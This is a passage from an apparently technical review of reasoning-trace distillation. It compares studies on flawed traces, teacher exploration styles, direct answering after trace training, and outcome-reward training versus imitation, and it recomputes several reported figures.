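The reverse experiment trained students on MMLU questions and tested them in mathematics. The most common errors in the traces were logical. Training on incorrect traces gave scores that were 3 to 4 points higher for three students and equal or slightly lower for the two largest. The results justify keeping some traces that a strict filter would discard, but they are weak evidence that mistakes themselves help transfer.

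### Invented steps and scrambled order

Traces that are wrong from beginning to end harm student models much more. Chandra and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 27B to write solutions with made-up formulas and false lemmas, then mixed these solutions with traces that had correct answers. Gemma 2 2B, trained on these mixtures, scored as follows on MATH500.

| Share of wholly flawed traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
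| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The same student scored 12% before any training and 19% after training on ordinary traces with wrong answers. So training on traces with wrong answers still helped the student, but training on traces with invented steps lowered its score.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested the effects of wrong steps and broken order separately. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 long mathematical traces from QwQ-32B-Preview that had correct answers, then repeated the training with altered versions. A separate model divided each trace into steps, which they shuffled, deleted or replaced with steps from other problems. They made these changes only in the thinking, not in the worked solution at the end. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

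| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.2 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All thinking steps deleted | 49.5 |
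| All thinking steps taken from other problems | 44.5 |

(Li, Cao and colleagues print 56.7 as the average before training, but their four scores average 54.2.)

The researchers conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. The results on structure are convincing. Shuffling all the steps removed most of the benefit, and training on traces that contained steps from other problems left the student performing well below where it started. The student still wrote long responses full of the phrases a careful reasoner uses, but it had not learned to reason carefully. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of its responses opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to correct.

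The claim about content is weaker, because random digits are an unusually harmless error. Suppose 70% of digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9. The original digit then appears 37% of the time, including chance matches, and each other digit appears 7% of the time. Where the student can work out the right digit, that digit is still the most likely one, so training mostly makes the student less certain. When every digit is random, each one appears 10% of the time and there is nothing left to learn. This would explain why the score barely falls with up to 70% of digits replaced and then collapses. Consistent errors, such as a repeated false formula, would give the student something wrong to learn.

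The wrong-answer result is also less precise than it looks, because most of the 3.2-point loss comes from AIME 2024, where the student solved three fewer of the 30 problems.

The row with all the thinking deleted compares training on long traces with training on worked solutions alone. The student trained only on worked solutions scored nearly 17 points lower than the one trained on full traces, and lower than its own score before training. All four tests were in mathematics, so the experiment does not show whether a well-ordered trace also transfers better to other fields.

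### When correct steps matter

Correct traces have a clear advantage over incorrect ones on tasks where a near miss is still wrong. In the arithmetic game Countdown, Chandra and colleagues found that training on correct traces gave about twice the accuracy of training on incorrect ones (36% against 16% for Gemma 2 2B, and 38% against 21% for Llama 3.1 8B). An incorrect Countdown trace ends with a formula that misses the target number, so it may teach the student to stop searching too soon.

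The student's prior knowledge probably matters too. The student in Li, Cao and colleagues' study solved 84.8% of MATH500 before training, so it could recognise most faulty arithmetic and had little mathematics left to learn. A student first exposed to a chemical rule in a trace has no prior knowledge of the rule to check it against. Yu and colleagues' science traces come closest to testing this, but they contained a competent teacher's natural mistakes, not systematically false facts.

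This suggests that occasional wrong results in the source field should do little harm to transfer, because the student won't need those results in another field. An error of method is more worrying, since the student could repeat it in any field.

### Two teachers and the same problems

Traces that all reach correct answers can still have very different effects on the students trained on them. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solve the same 500,000 or so difficult mathematics problems, and kept only the traces with correct answers. Students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces reached a lower loss than those trained on gpt-oss's (about 0.2 to 0.3 per token, compared with about 0.6), but did worse on five other sets of mathematics problems.

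| Student | DeepSeek-R1 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Longer training did not close the gap for the two students that received it. Raising the limit on response length from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens did not close it either, so the DeepSeek-R1 students were not just running out of tokens.

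The low loss comes mostly from averaging. The words that steer the reasoning, such as "perhaps" and "thus", were about equally hard to predict in both sets, with average losses of 1.5 and 1.8 after training. But DeepSeek-R1's traces contain a larger share of routine text that any student predicts easily. If hard tokens have a loss of 1.6 and easy ones 0.05, a text with 10% hard tokens averages about 0.2 and a text with 35% averages about 0.6. So a student can reach a much lower loss without learning the important decisions any better.

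Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to how the two teachers explore. They had another model label each step in 100 traces per teacher as proposing a new idea, deducing something from the current one, checking, or going back. DeepSeek-R1 proposed a new idea in 33.3% of its steps and gpt-oss in 22.5%. DeepSeek-R1's traces also had more than twice as many steps, so they contained about 87 proposals each, compared with 25 for gpt-oss.

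DeepSeek-R1 also followed one proposal directly with another more often than gpt-oss did (53% of the time, compared with 34%). Its students learned to do the same. On a problem about a parabola and a rotated copy of it, for example, Qwen3-8B wrote one "perhaps" after another with little calculation in between, and some of these were guesses about the form of the expected answer.

If many of DeepSeek-R1's steps don't help reach the answer, removing some should do little harm. Li, Xi and colleagues deleted a random 10% of steps from every trace and retrained the students. Students trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces lost little accuracy and sometimes improved, while those trained on gpt-oss traces lost clearly more. This is consistent with Li, Cao and colleagues' finding that deleting steps does harm, because they deleted at least a third of the steps.

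The more practical test was to drop the DeepSeek-R1 traces with the most branching, measured by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps", "another" and "alternatively". The table gives average scores, with responses of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Training traces | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek-R1 traces | 57.4 | 49.5 |
| Without the 20% that branch most | 59.4 | 51.2 |
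| Without the 20% that branch least | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| Without the longest 20% | 54.5 | 44.4 |
| All gpt-oss-120b traces | 62.7 | 54.6 |

Removing the traces that branch most improved results, while removing those that branch least made them slightly worse, so having less data does not explain the gain. Shorter traces don't explain it either, because removing the longest ones hurt results. But removing the traces that branch most closed only a little over a third of the gap to gpt-oss, so either much of the harmful branching remained or the two teachers differ in other ways that matter.

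Li, Xi and colleagues tested only mathematics, so the generalisation they write about is to new test sets for the same skill. Too much branching could well hurt in other fields, because the habit does not depend on the subject. But trying a second approach can also help a student model recall a useful fact. When Ren's group compared traces, Qwen3-8B did much better in science and programming when trained on DeepSeek-R1's than on Qwen3-32B's. The useful amount of exploration may differ between a competition problem and a question that depends on knowledge.

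### How well students learn when to think

Good reasoning includes spending more effort on harder problems. Hu, Peng and colleagues tested whether distillation teaches this to student models in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026). They gave arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning problems to DeepSeek-R1 and to six students of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters trained on its traces, then compared the length of each trace with the time people needed for the same problem.

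The average correlation between trace length and human response time was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 for its students, and 0.53 for comparable models without trace training. The students wrote about as much as the teacher overall, but the length of their traces varied differently from problem to problem.

In Hu and colleagues' study, the students averaged 90.0% accuracy and the comparison models 85.7%, with large gains on syllogisms (83.9% to 96.4%) and on problems about relations between objects (78.7% to 87.2%). These results are evidence against the study's strong conclusion that the students only imitate the look of reasoning. Human response time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a problem is for a language model.

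They also report that distillation multiplies the number of tokens per correct answer by about 2.44. That figure comes from averages, so it can't show that students lengthen easy and hard responses by the same factor. The weaker correlation is better evidence that students learn to write long traces more readily than they learn when to write them. In a new field, a student may therefore use thousands of tokens on a question that needs only one fact.

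### Text that suits the student

Some traces may teach better because they resemble what the student model would write. Chandra and colleagues compared model-written traces with the human-written solutions in each dataset. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B scored 29% when trained on human solutions, 38% on correct traces from a larger Gemma model, and 40% on traces that all had wrong answers. On MATH500, the scores were 17%, 23% and 19%.

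The larger model paraphrased the human solutions, without adding anything, as a test of whether style was the cause. Training on the paraphrases raised the 2B student's score on MATH500 from 17% to 20% and a 9B student's from 30% to 37%. The 9B student scored 34% when trained on the teacher's own correct traces. The paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the student than the originals, with a perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is) of 3.87 against 4.00. That difference seems unlikely to account for a gain of 7 points. The paraphrases may also have been clearer, or have spelled out steps that people leave implicit.

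Traces that are easy to predict aren't necessarily useful for training. The 2B student found the wholly flawed traces about as easy to predict as the correct ones, with starting losses of 0.59 and 0.57, but training on the flawed traces ruined its performance. DeepSeek-R1's traces were easier to fit than those of gpt-oss, but training on them helped less.

Training on an unfamiliar style can still hurt a student's performance, even when the text contains no difficult reasoning. A student fine-tuned on another model's replies to everyday chat requests can keep its scores on multiple-choice questions but do much worse in mathematics, sometimes even when the other model is stronger. This is probably because the student adopts a writing style in which it has not practiced reasoning. A little further training on its own earlier chat replies usually restores most of the lost accuracy, so the ability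 seems to remain.

Some of the early drops in performance after trace distillation may have the same cause. The student model may stop using its own method before it can use the teacher's. If so, a low score in an unseen domain would not mean that it has lost the relevant knowledge.

In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) tried to change only the style of a strong teacher's reasoning while keeping its answers. The training data came from 5,000 steps in coding sessions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the student was Qwen3.5-9B. Wang trained a generator on conversations by Qwen3.8-Max, a larger model from the student's family, to reconstruct the reasoning from everything else in the conversation, including the answer. Wang then trained a second model, the critic, to distinguish genuine traces from generated ones, and trained the generator further to produce traces that the critic would classify as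 genuine. Finally, the generator wrote new reasoning for Claude's answers.

Wang also collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and added reasoning to them with either this generator or an earlier method called TraceInversion. The table gives the share of problems solved on two programming tests at the end of training.

| Reasoning | Answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
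| Generated in the Qwen style | Claude Fable 5 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |
| TraceInversion | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Generated in the Qwen style | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.2 | 60.1 |

The first two rows share their questions and answers, so the gains of 3.7 and 7.1 points come from the reasoning. However, these results rest on a single training run for each kind of reasoning. The lead on HumanEval+ is six problems, and the score of the student trained on Claude's reasoning fell from 66.5% to 33.5% and then rose to 64.6% during training. The lead on MBPP+ is more reliable because it held at all five points where Wang tested the students. Wang's paper also refers readers to a data service that provides Qwen-style traces, which is another reason to wait for others to repeat the result.

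The third row counts against the explanation that familiar style makes the difference, because the student did much worse with Qwen3.8-Max's own traces, which are genuine examples of the family style. Wang argues that a teacher's ability limits what its student can achieve, and guesses that students of a model that was itself distilled tend to get stuck in repetitive loops. But both the answers and the reasoning are different in that row, so we can't tell which of them made the student worse.

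The last two rows have the same answers but differ by more than 50 points, which shows how much badly written reasoning can hurt performance. According to Wang, the TraceInversion traces often restated the answer instead of deriving it, so unfamiliar wording was not their only flaw. The repaired drafts in the experiments by Li, Shi and colleagues avoided both flaws because they began in the student's own words and their steps led to the answer.

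All five students scored within 1.6 points of each other on three general-knowledge tests. They answered without writing any reasoning, so the tests could hardly have shown whether some had learned a better way to work through problems. Wang did not test the students' written reasoning outside programming and did not train any of them on final answers alone.

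## Whether the gain remains when the student answers directly

A student trained on reasoning steps usually writes steps when tested too, so its advantage may come from the extra computation rather than from better learning. A developer who needs short, fast responses benefits only from what the student can do without writing them out.

Testing the trace student both with and without written steps separates the two effects. Its advantage over an answer-only student is then the sum of

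gain from writing steps = accuracy(trace student, with steps) − accuracy(trace student, direct)

and

lasting gain = accuracy(trace student, direct) − accuracy(answer-only student, direct).

If a student has only been trained to write steps first, it is hard to measure how much of the gain remains when it answers directly, because a low score may only mean that the format is unfamiliar. Most researchers have therefore trained the student on both explanations and direct answers.

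### Explanations placed after the answer

Hsieh and colleagues, in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), did this by making the answer and the explanation separate tasks. One prefix on the question tells the student to write the answer, and another tells it to write the teacher's explanation. Training minimises

L = L(answer) + λ L(explanation)

where λ sets the weight of the explanation. The test uses only the answer prefix, so any advantage over answer-only training must be a lasting gain. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, however, this method did worse than bare answers on unseen test sets.

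Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, kept the explanation and answer in one training target but put the answer first. Their students were GPT-2 XL, Phi-1.5 and Gemma 2B, all with fewer than about 3 billion parameters. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received each question with its correct answer and wrote explanations averaging 36 tokens.

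The datasets were CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and QuaRel (comparisons of physical quantities such as friction), all multiple-choice. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three students.

| Training target | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Explanation, then answer | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Answer, then explanation | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
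| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

Putting the answer before the explanation gave the best result of the three unaltered formats for every student on every dataset. The largest gain over training on answers alone was Phi-1.5's on OpenBookQA, from 56.8% to 72.5%. These students answered before explaining, so extra computation at test time cannot account for the gain.

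The explanation did not have to make sense either. Shuffling its words made little difference when it came after the answer, and 15 tokens were enough if they were the ones that most influenced the answer in a trained GPT-2. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can throw a baseball faster, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Words that merely resembled the answer did not help. The students seem to have learned associations between the question and the answer rather than how to derive the answer.

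To test the effect of extra computation alone, Wadhwa and colleagues also put a row of meaningless tokens before GPT-2's answer. Accuracy rose with up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and eventually fell. It never reached the accuracy of the students trained on explanations.

The comparison between the two orders cannot show that reasoning before answering is unhelpful, because every example explanation given to the teacher began with "The answer is" and the correct option. A student trained on explanations in this style states its answer before its reasons, even in the format meant to put reasoning first.

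All the test questions also came from the datasets the students had trained on, so the results don't measure transfer to unseen domains. None of the three tasks needs a long calculation, where the order should matter much more. *SCOTT* (2023) raises the related objection that if the student explains after answering or as a separate task, the explanation plays no part in producing the answer and may not reflect how the student reached it.

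### Learning only the answers of a teacher that reasons

A developer can also let the teacher reason and then discard the reasoning. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student, so their experiments test whether the steps can be removed but not whether the gain transfers to a smaller model. The teacher produced intermediate text, such as a rephrased question or a step-by-step solution, to help it answer unlabelled questions. For most tasks, they kept only answers that stayed consistent across repeated attempts or reordered inputs. They then trained the student to give the answers directly.

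| Task | Direct, before training | With intermediate text | Direct, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Questions with a biased hint | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Judging responses (MT-bench) | 28.1 | 64.5 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

(The judging scores are rates of agreement with human experts, and the untrained model saw eight solved examples, without steps, on GSM8K.)

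On four of the five tasks, the student answered directly and still kept or exceeded the gain from writing intermediate text. Some of the improvement came from practice on the task and from filtering the teacher's answers. In the last-letter task, training on the model's own direct answers already raised accuracy to 69.5%, and training on the reasoning teacher's answers without the consistency filter raised it to 87.5%.

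The student failed completely on GSM8K. About 43% of the training answers were wrong, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, because Cobbe and colleagues' student also did badly when trained on correct final answers. A word problem often needs several calculations, each using the result of the one before, and a student that answers directly has to finish them all before it writes the first digit.

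How well a model answers without writing out its steps may also depend on its earlier training. *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that large reasoning models can solve hard problems with almost direct answers, while ordinary language models cannot.

The judging task includes a rare test of transfer. The student trained on comparisons of responses from one collection of conversations, then judged responses in MT-bench, which covers eight areas including writing, mathematics and coding. One copy of the student learned to write a full evaluation before its verdict, and another learned to give only the verdict. The verdict-only copy agreed with human experts more often in six of the eight areas, including mathematics (77.0% against 67.8%), and about equally often in the other two. Training on verdicts alone therefore transferred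 better here, even though the other copy could write out its reasoning before answering. But the student was not small, at 70 billion parameters, and the task was to choose between two responses or call a tie.

### Hidden steps in place of written ones

A student can also do extra computation without writing extra text, by producing a series of internal vectors, or hidden steps, before its answer. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* found that hidden steps made almost no difference when the student trained only on final answers, which didn't teach it how to use them. On augmented GSM8K, Llama 3.2 1B scored 33.8% with hidden steps, 33.0% with no steps and 60.2% with written steps. GPT-2 showed the same pattern, scoring 18.3%, 18.7% and 43.1% respectively.

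Hidden steps worked much better when written steps guided their training. The procedure first replaces the first written step with a vector while the student still learns to write the rest. After every three passes over the data, it replaces another step, until only vectors and the answer remain. This raised GPT-2's accuracy to 31.2%. Adding a second network that reconstructs each written step from its vector raised it to 34.9%, and using two vectors per step raised it to 39.1%. That last result closes about five-sixths of the accuracy gap between training on answers alone and training on written steps.

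On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, GPT-2 scored higher with guided hidden steps (97.4%) than with written ones (80.8%). Training on answers alone gave 78.6%, with or without hidden steps. Training on traces can therefore teach a student to compute in a way it doesn't have to write out, but the student still does extra computation before it answers.

All the GPT-2 students were first trained to write full solutions for 11 passes over the data. The answer-only student scored only 18.7%, which suggests that this earlier training does little for direct answers to word problems, although there was no student without it for comparison. Each student was tested on the same task it was trained on.

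### One student with two ways of answering

Mixing full reasoning traces with shorter targets gives the student practice at both long and short responses. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on DeepSeek-R1's responses to questions from many fields. Some targets contained the full trace, and others only the condensed response that came after it, which is a worked solution and not a bare answer. Each prompt instructed the student either to think carefully or to answer directly.

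The table gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and the average response length in tokens. The untrained student scored 29.0%.

| Training targets | Accuracy, direct | Length, direct | Accuracy, thinking | Length, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 34.0 | 321 | – | – |
| Full traces | 36.3 | 5,134 | 37.6 | 8,741 |
| Random mixture, 60% traces | 34.1 | 730 | 37.5 | 7,140 |
| Traces for harder questions only | 34.5 | 799 | 38.9 | 7,562 |

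The student trained only on traces still wrote more than 5,000 tokens when told to answer directly, so its 36.3% score doesn't measure direct answering. The mixed students did keep their responses fairly short, and those responses scored about the same as those of the student trained on worked solutions. The mixed students outscored that student, by 3.5 to 4.9 points, only when they wrote at length. With smaller shares of traces (20% or 40%), their short responses were slightly worse than the worked-solution student's.

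In another run, Li, Emad and colleagues limited the training examples to 8,192 tokens. The resulting trace student did answer briefly when told to, averaging 372 tokens, and scored 32.1%, about 2 points below the worked-solution student. This is the closest the study comes to measuring the lasting gain, but the training examples differed, and 2 points on this test is only about four questions.

These results suggest that most of the benefit of training on traces came from the students writing out their reasoning before answering. But GPQA-Diamond doesn't test these students on an unseen domain, because their training questions included science.

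### Turning off long thinking after training

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, tried to remove the habit from students that had already learned it. They trained three students, each with at most about 1 billion parameters, on three teacher families' solutions to MATH problems. They kept the students' original weights fixed and trained only a small update with 16 directions in each layer. Students whose teachers thought at length shared roughly 5 to 8 of these directions.

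Removing the shared directions cut the rate of words such as "wait" by at least 90%. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of student and teacher family, on 200 problems from MATH500.

| Student | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.9 | 813 |
| Trained on long traces | 13.9 | 4,820 |
| Long traces, shared directions removed | 24.7 | 1,075 |
| Long traces, responses cut to a similar length | 16.0 | 1,076 |
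| Trained on short solutions | 24.3 | 1,218 |

Turning off long thinking helped far more than cutting the responses short, but the student still did no better than before training, so there was no sign that the long output had been masking an improvement. However, students this small often get worse when trained on long traces, so this one may have learned little that was useful. A larger student that gains from traces could give a different result.

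The location of the habit is also uncertain. For two of the three teacher families, the edit brought students back to within 1.3 points of their accuracy before training, so it may have undone most of the training. Removing the strongest directions in the update, without checking whether students shared them, often worked almost as well.

The same edit also turned off long thinking on GPQA-Diamond, so the habit had carried over to science questions even though the training covered only mathematics. Accuracy there was below chance with or without the edit, so we can't tell from this test whether any skill carried over as well.

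### The missing comparison across fields

How much of the gain remains when a small student answers directly in an unseen field is unknown. None of these experiments trains the same small student on one field, once on reasoning traces and once on final answers alone, and then tests both versions in another field with and without written steps. Wadhwa and colleagues and the work on hidden steps kept to the source task, and Li, Emad and colleagues trained on questions from many fields rather than one. The judging experiment measured transfer, but on a much larger student.

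### Students that stop reasoning

Training without traces can also damage a student that already reasons, an effect researchers have measured across fields. After Twist and colleagues fine-tuned their four students on chemistry answers without traces, two of them, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, wrote no valid traces on chemistry questions. Their chemistry accuracy still rose to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who checked only the source task would have seen nothing wrong.

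Performance suffered in mathematics. When trained in its default format, which puts an empty thinking block before each answer, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid reasoning trace for only 60% of GSM8K problems. It got 80% of the problems right overall and 98% when it wrote a valid trace, which implies about 53% when it didn't. Part of that gap may be because the student skipped its reasoning on harder problems. Still, the high accuracy with traces suggests that the student kept its ability to solve these problems but became less likely to use it.

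The safer format varied by student. Omitting the thinking block was safer for Qwen3-8B. For a Llama student trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, omitting it reduced valid traces on GSM8K to 58%, while an empty block kept them at 100%. Nearly all of Nemotron-7B's GSM8K traces stayed valid with either format. Losses were generally smaller on programming.

A simple remedy is to leave the empty block in the training text but exclude it from the loss, so that training no longer teaches the student to skip its reasoning. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, this kept the rate of valid traces high in both mathematics and programming. Adding short traces by GPT-5 mini to the chemistry answers also worked for these two students and for the Llama student, but it failed for the fourth, Olmo-3-7B, which then completed a valid trace on only 22% of GSM8K problems. Most of Olmo's unfinished traces stopped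 well before the length limit, so a larger token budget would not have fixed them.

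## Rewarding correct answers instead of imitating steps

Answer-only distillation can teach a student to skip its reasoning because the target text contains no steps. A developer can instead use the same answers for reinforcement learning with outcome reward, in which the student writes its own steps and only its final answer is checked. This method needs questions with known answers but no teacher.

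### How outcome reward works

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define the quantity that training pushes up as the expected reward,

J = average over questions q of E[r(q, y)]

where y is a response that the student itself writes to q, and r is 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A common training method, GRPO, works as follows:

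1. The student writes several responses to the same question, often 16, each with its own steps and answer.

2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage, A.

4. Training minimises the average of −A × log P(y | q). This makes all the tokens in a correct response more probable, including its steps, and all the tokens in a wrong response less probable.

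Suppose the student tries the problem about Natalia's clips 16 times and gets the correct answer, 72, four times. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 responses are wrong, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the question. A student with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time, so a weak student learns slowly from outcome reward.

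Answer-only distillation uses the same known answer but trains the student to write "72" directly after the question. With outcome reward, the student also practises the calculation 48 ÷ 2 = 24, because that step is part of a rewarded response. Success with outcome reward therefore shows that correct answers can be enough supervision for learning to reason, but not that training on bare answers would work.

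The drawback is that the student gets one reward for a whole response, which doesn't identify the step that was wrong. Faulty reasoning that happens to reach 72 gets the same reward as a sound solution. In trace distillation, by contrast, the student gets a training signal from every token of the teacher's trace.

### The same mathematics questions, imitated or rewarded

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three versions of Qwen3-14B on about 47,000 mathematics questions. The first imitated Qwen3-32B's responses with thinking switched on. The second imitated the same teacher's responses with thinking switched off, which were probably worked solutions. For both, the researchers kept only responses with correct answers. The third was rewarded for correct final answers.

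All three runs made about one and a half passes over the questions, but the rewarded student wrote 16 responses each time it saw a question, over 1.1 million in total. The number of passes therefore greatly understates the computation used to train it.

The tests fall into three groups. The second group has GPQA, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (questions from health-care exams). The third has tests that Huan and colleagues think need little reasoning: CoQA (questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time), IFEval (following instructions) and HaluEval (spotting false statements).

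| Test | Untrained | Thinking on | Thinking off | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| **Mathematics, average** | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
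| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| **Other reasoning, average** | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| **Little reasoning, average** | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(These averages come from the individual scores. For other reasoning, Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for the rewarded student and 45.2 for the student with thinking off, which do not match their own rows.)

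The student rewarded for correct answers beat the untrained model on all 12 tests, while both students trained by imitation got worse at programming and following instructions. Chu and colleagues had found a similar contrast in card games and navigation. But on other reasoning tests, the rewarded student led the student trained on thinking traces by 5.7 points, although the printed averages give a lead of 14.7. Most of the 5.7 points come from LiveCodeBench. On GPQA the lead is 1.8 points, or about four questions.

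The imitating student trained on long traces scored 17.5 points higher in mathematics and 7.2 points higher on GPQA than the one trained on shorter responses, but the two scored almost the same on the other three reasoning tests. Both training runs were short, which can understate the benefit of traces.

Some scores fell too far to be explained by a loss of ability. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so a student that guessed would score far above 2.3%. The imitating students had probably stopped giving answers in the format the scoring program expected. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the same base model's HaluEval score rose from 54.7% to 72.8% after eight passes over mathematical traces.

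### The Transferability Index

To compare models with different gains in mathematics, Huan and colleagues divide the gain elsewhere by the gain in mathematics. They first compute the average relative gain for each group of tests,

G = average over the tests in the group of (score after training − score before) / score before

and then the Transferability Index,

TI = 100 × G(other group) / G(mathematics).

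A positive index means a gain in mathematics came with a gain elsewhere. Its size is much harder to interpret. The table gives the index for other reasoning as printed, as recomputed from the scores, and as recalculated without ACPBench.

| Student | Printed | Recomputed | Without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | +68.6 | +85.7 | −0.5 |
| Thinking off | +741.5 | +741.5 | −24.9 |
| Outcome reward | +79.6 | +83.9 | +15.0 |

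The student trained with thinking off scored almost nine times as high on the index as either of the others because it improved so little in mathematics. Its average relative gain in other reasoning was 134%, about the same as the 135% for the student trained with thinking on. The index divides that gain by the gain in mathematics, which was only 18% with thinking off, compared with 157% with thinking on.

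A small denominator also exaggerates losses. On the tests that need little reasoning, the student with thinking off lost less on average than the one with thinking on (45% versus 65%), but its index is much lower (−250.2 versus −41.2).

Relative gains cause a second problem, because a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. ACPBench rose from 10.7% to between 65% and 69% for all three students, a relative gain of roughly 500%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same untrained model. The 10.7% therefore probably reflects how answers were formatted or extracted, as does most of the apparent transfer. Without ACPBench, only the rewarded student has a positive index.

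The sign of the index is more informative than its size. Huan and colleagues also examined released models. On the tests that need little reasoning, all nine models trained by imitation had a negative index, while five of the six trained with reward had a positive one. But seven of the nine imitation-trained models started from versions already trained to follow instructions, and none of the six reward-trained models did, so the imitation-trained group had more instruction-following skill to lose.

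### Drift from the base model

Outcome reward may preserve other skills because it changes the student less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student before and after training,

D = average over questions q of Σ P₀(y | q) log [P₀(y | q) / P(y | q)]

where the sum runs over possible responses y, P₀ is the probability that the base model gives each one, and P is the trained student's probability. D is zero if nothing has changed, and grows as the student stops producing responses that the base model often gave. The questions come from the new task, so a developer can measure drift without testing the older skills.

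They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, with dozens of training settings, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same score on the new task, the student lost more of its older skills when trained by imitation than when trained by reward. A curve based on drift alone accounted for 71% of the variation in these losses.

Shenfeld and colleagues got a clearer result from a much smaller network. They trained it to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. Drift accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot of its earlier task, recognising items of clothing. When it imitated the correct labels closest to what it already tended to output, it forgot even less than when it was trained with reward. The forgetting therefore came from unfamiliar targets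 rather than from imitation itself.

They then tested which feature of reward training keeps drift small. On the chemistry task, they compared two methods in which the student learned from its own fresh responses with two that used responses from elsewhere. The student drifted little when it learned from its own responses, even without a penalty for wrong ones. This fits the results of Li, Shi and colleagues, whose student models largely kept their scores on unseen test sets after training on their own unedited traces.

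Suppose a base model solves a problem by a familiar method 39.9% of the time, by a rare method 0.1% of the time, and fails otherwise. Training it on its own correct responses moves it towards using the familiar method 99.75% of the time, where its divergence from the base model is log(1/0.4), or about 0.9. Training it to imitate a teacher that always uses the rare method moves it towards a divergence of log(1/0.001), or about 6.9, although both trained models end up solving the problem every time.

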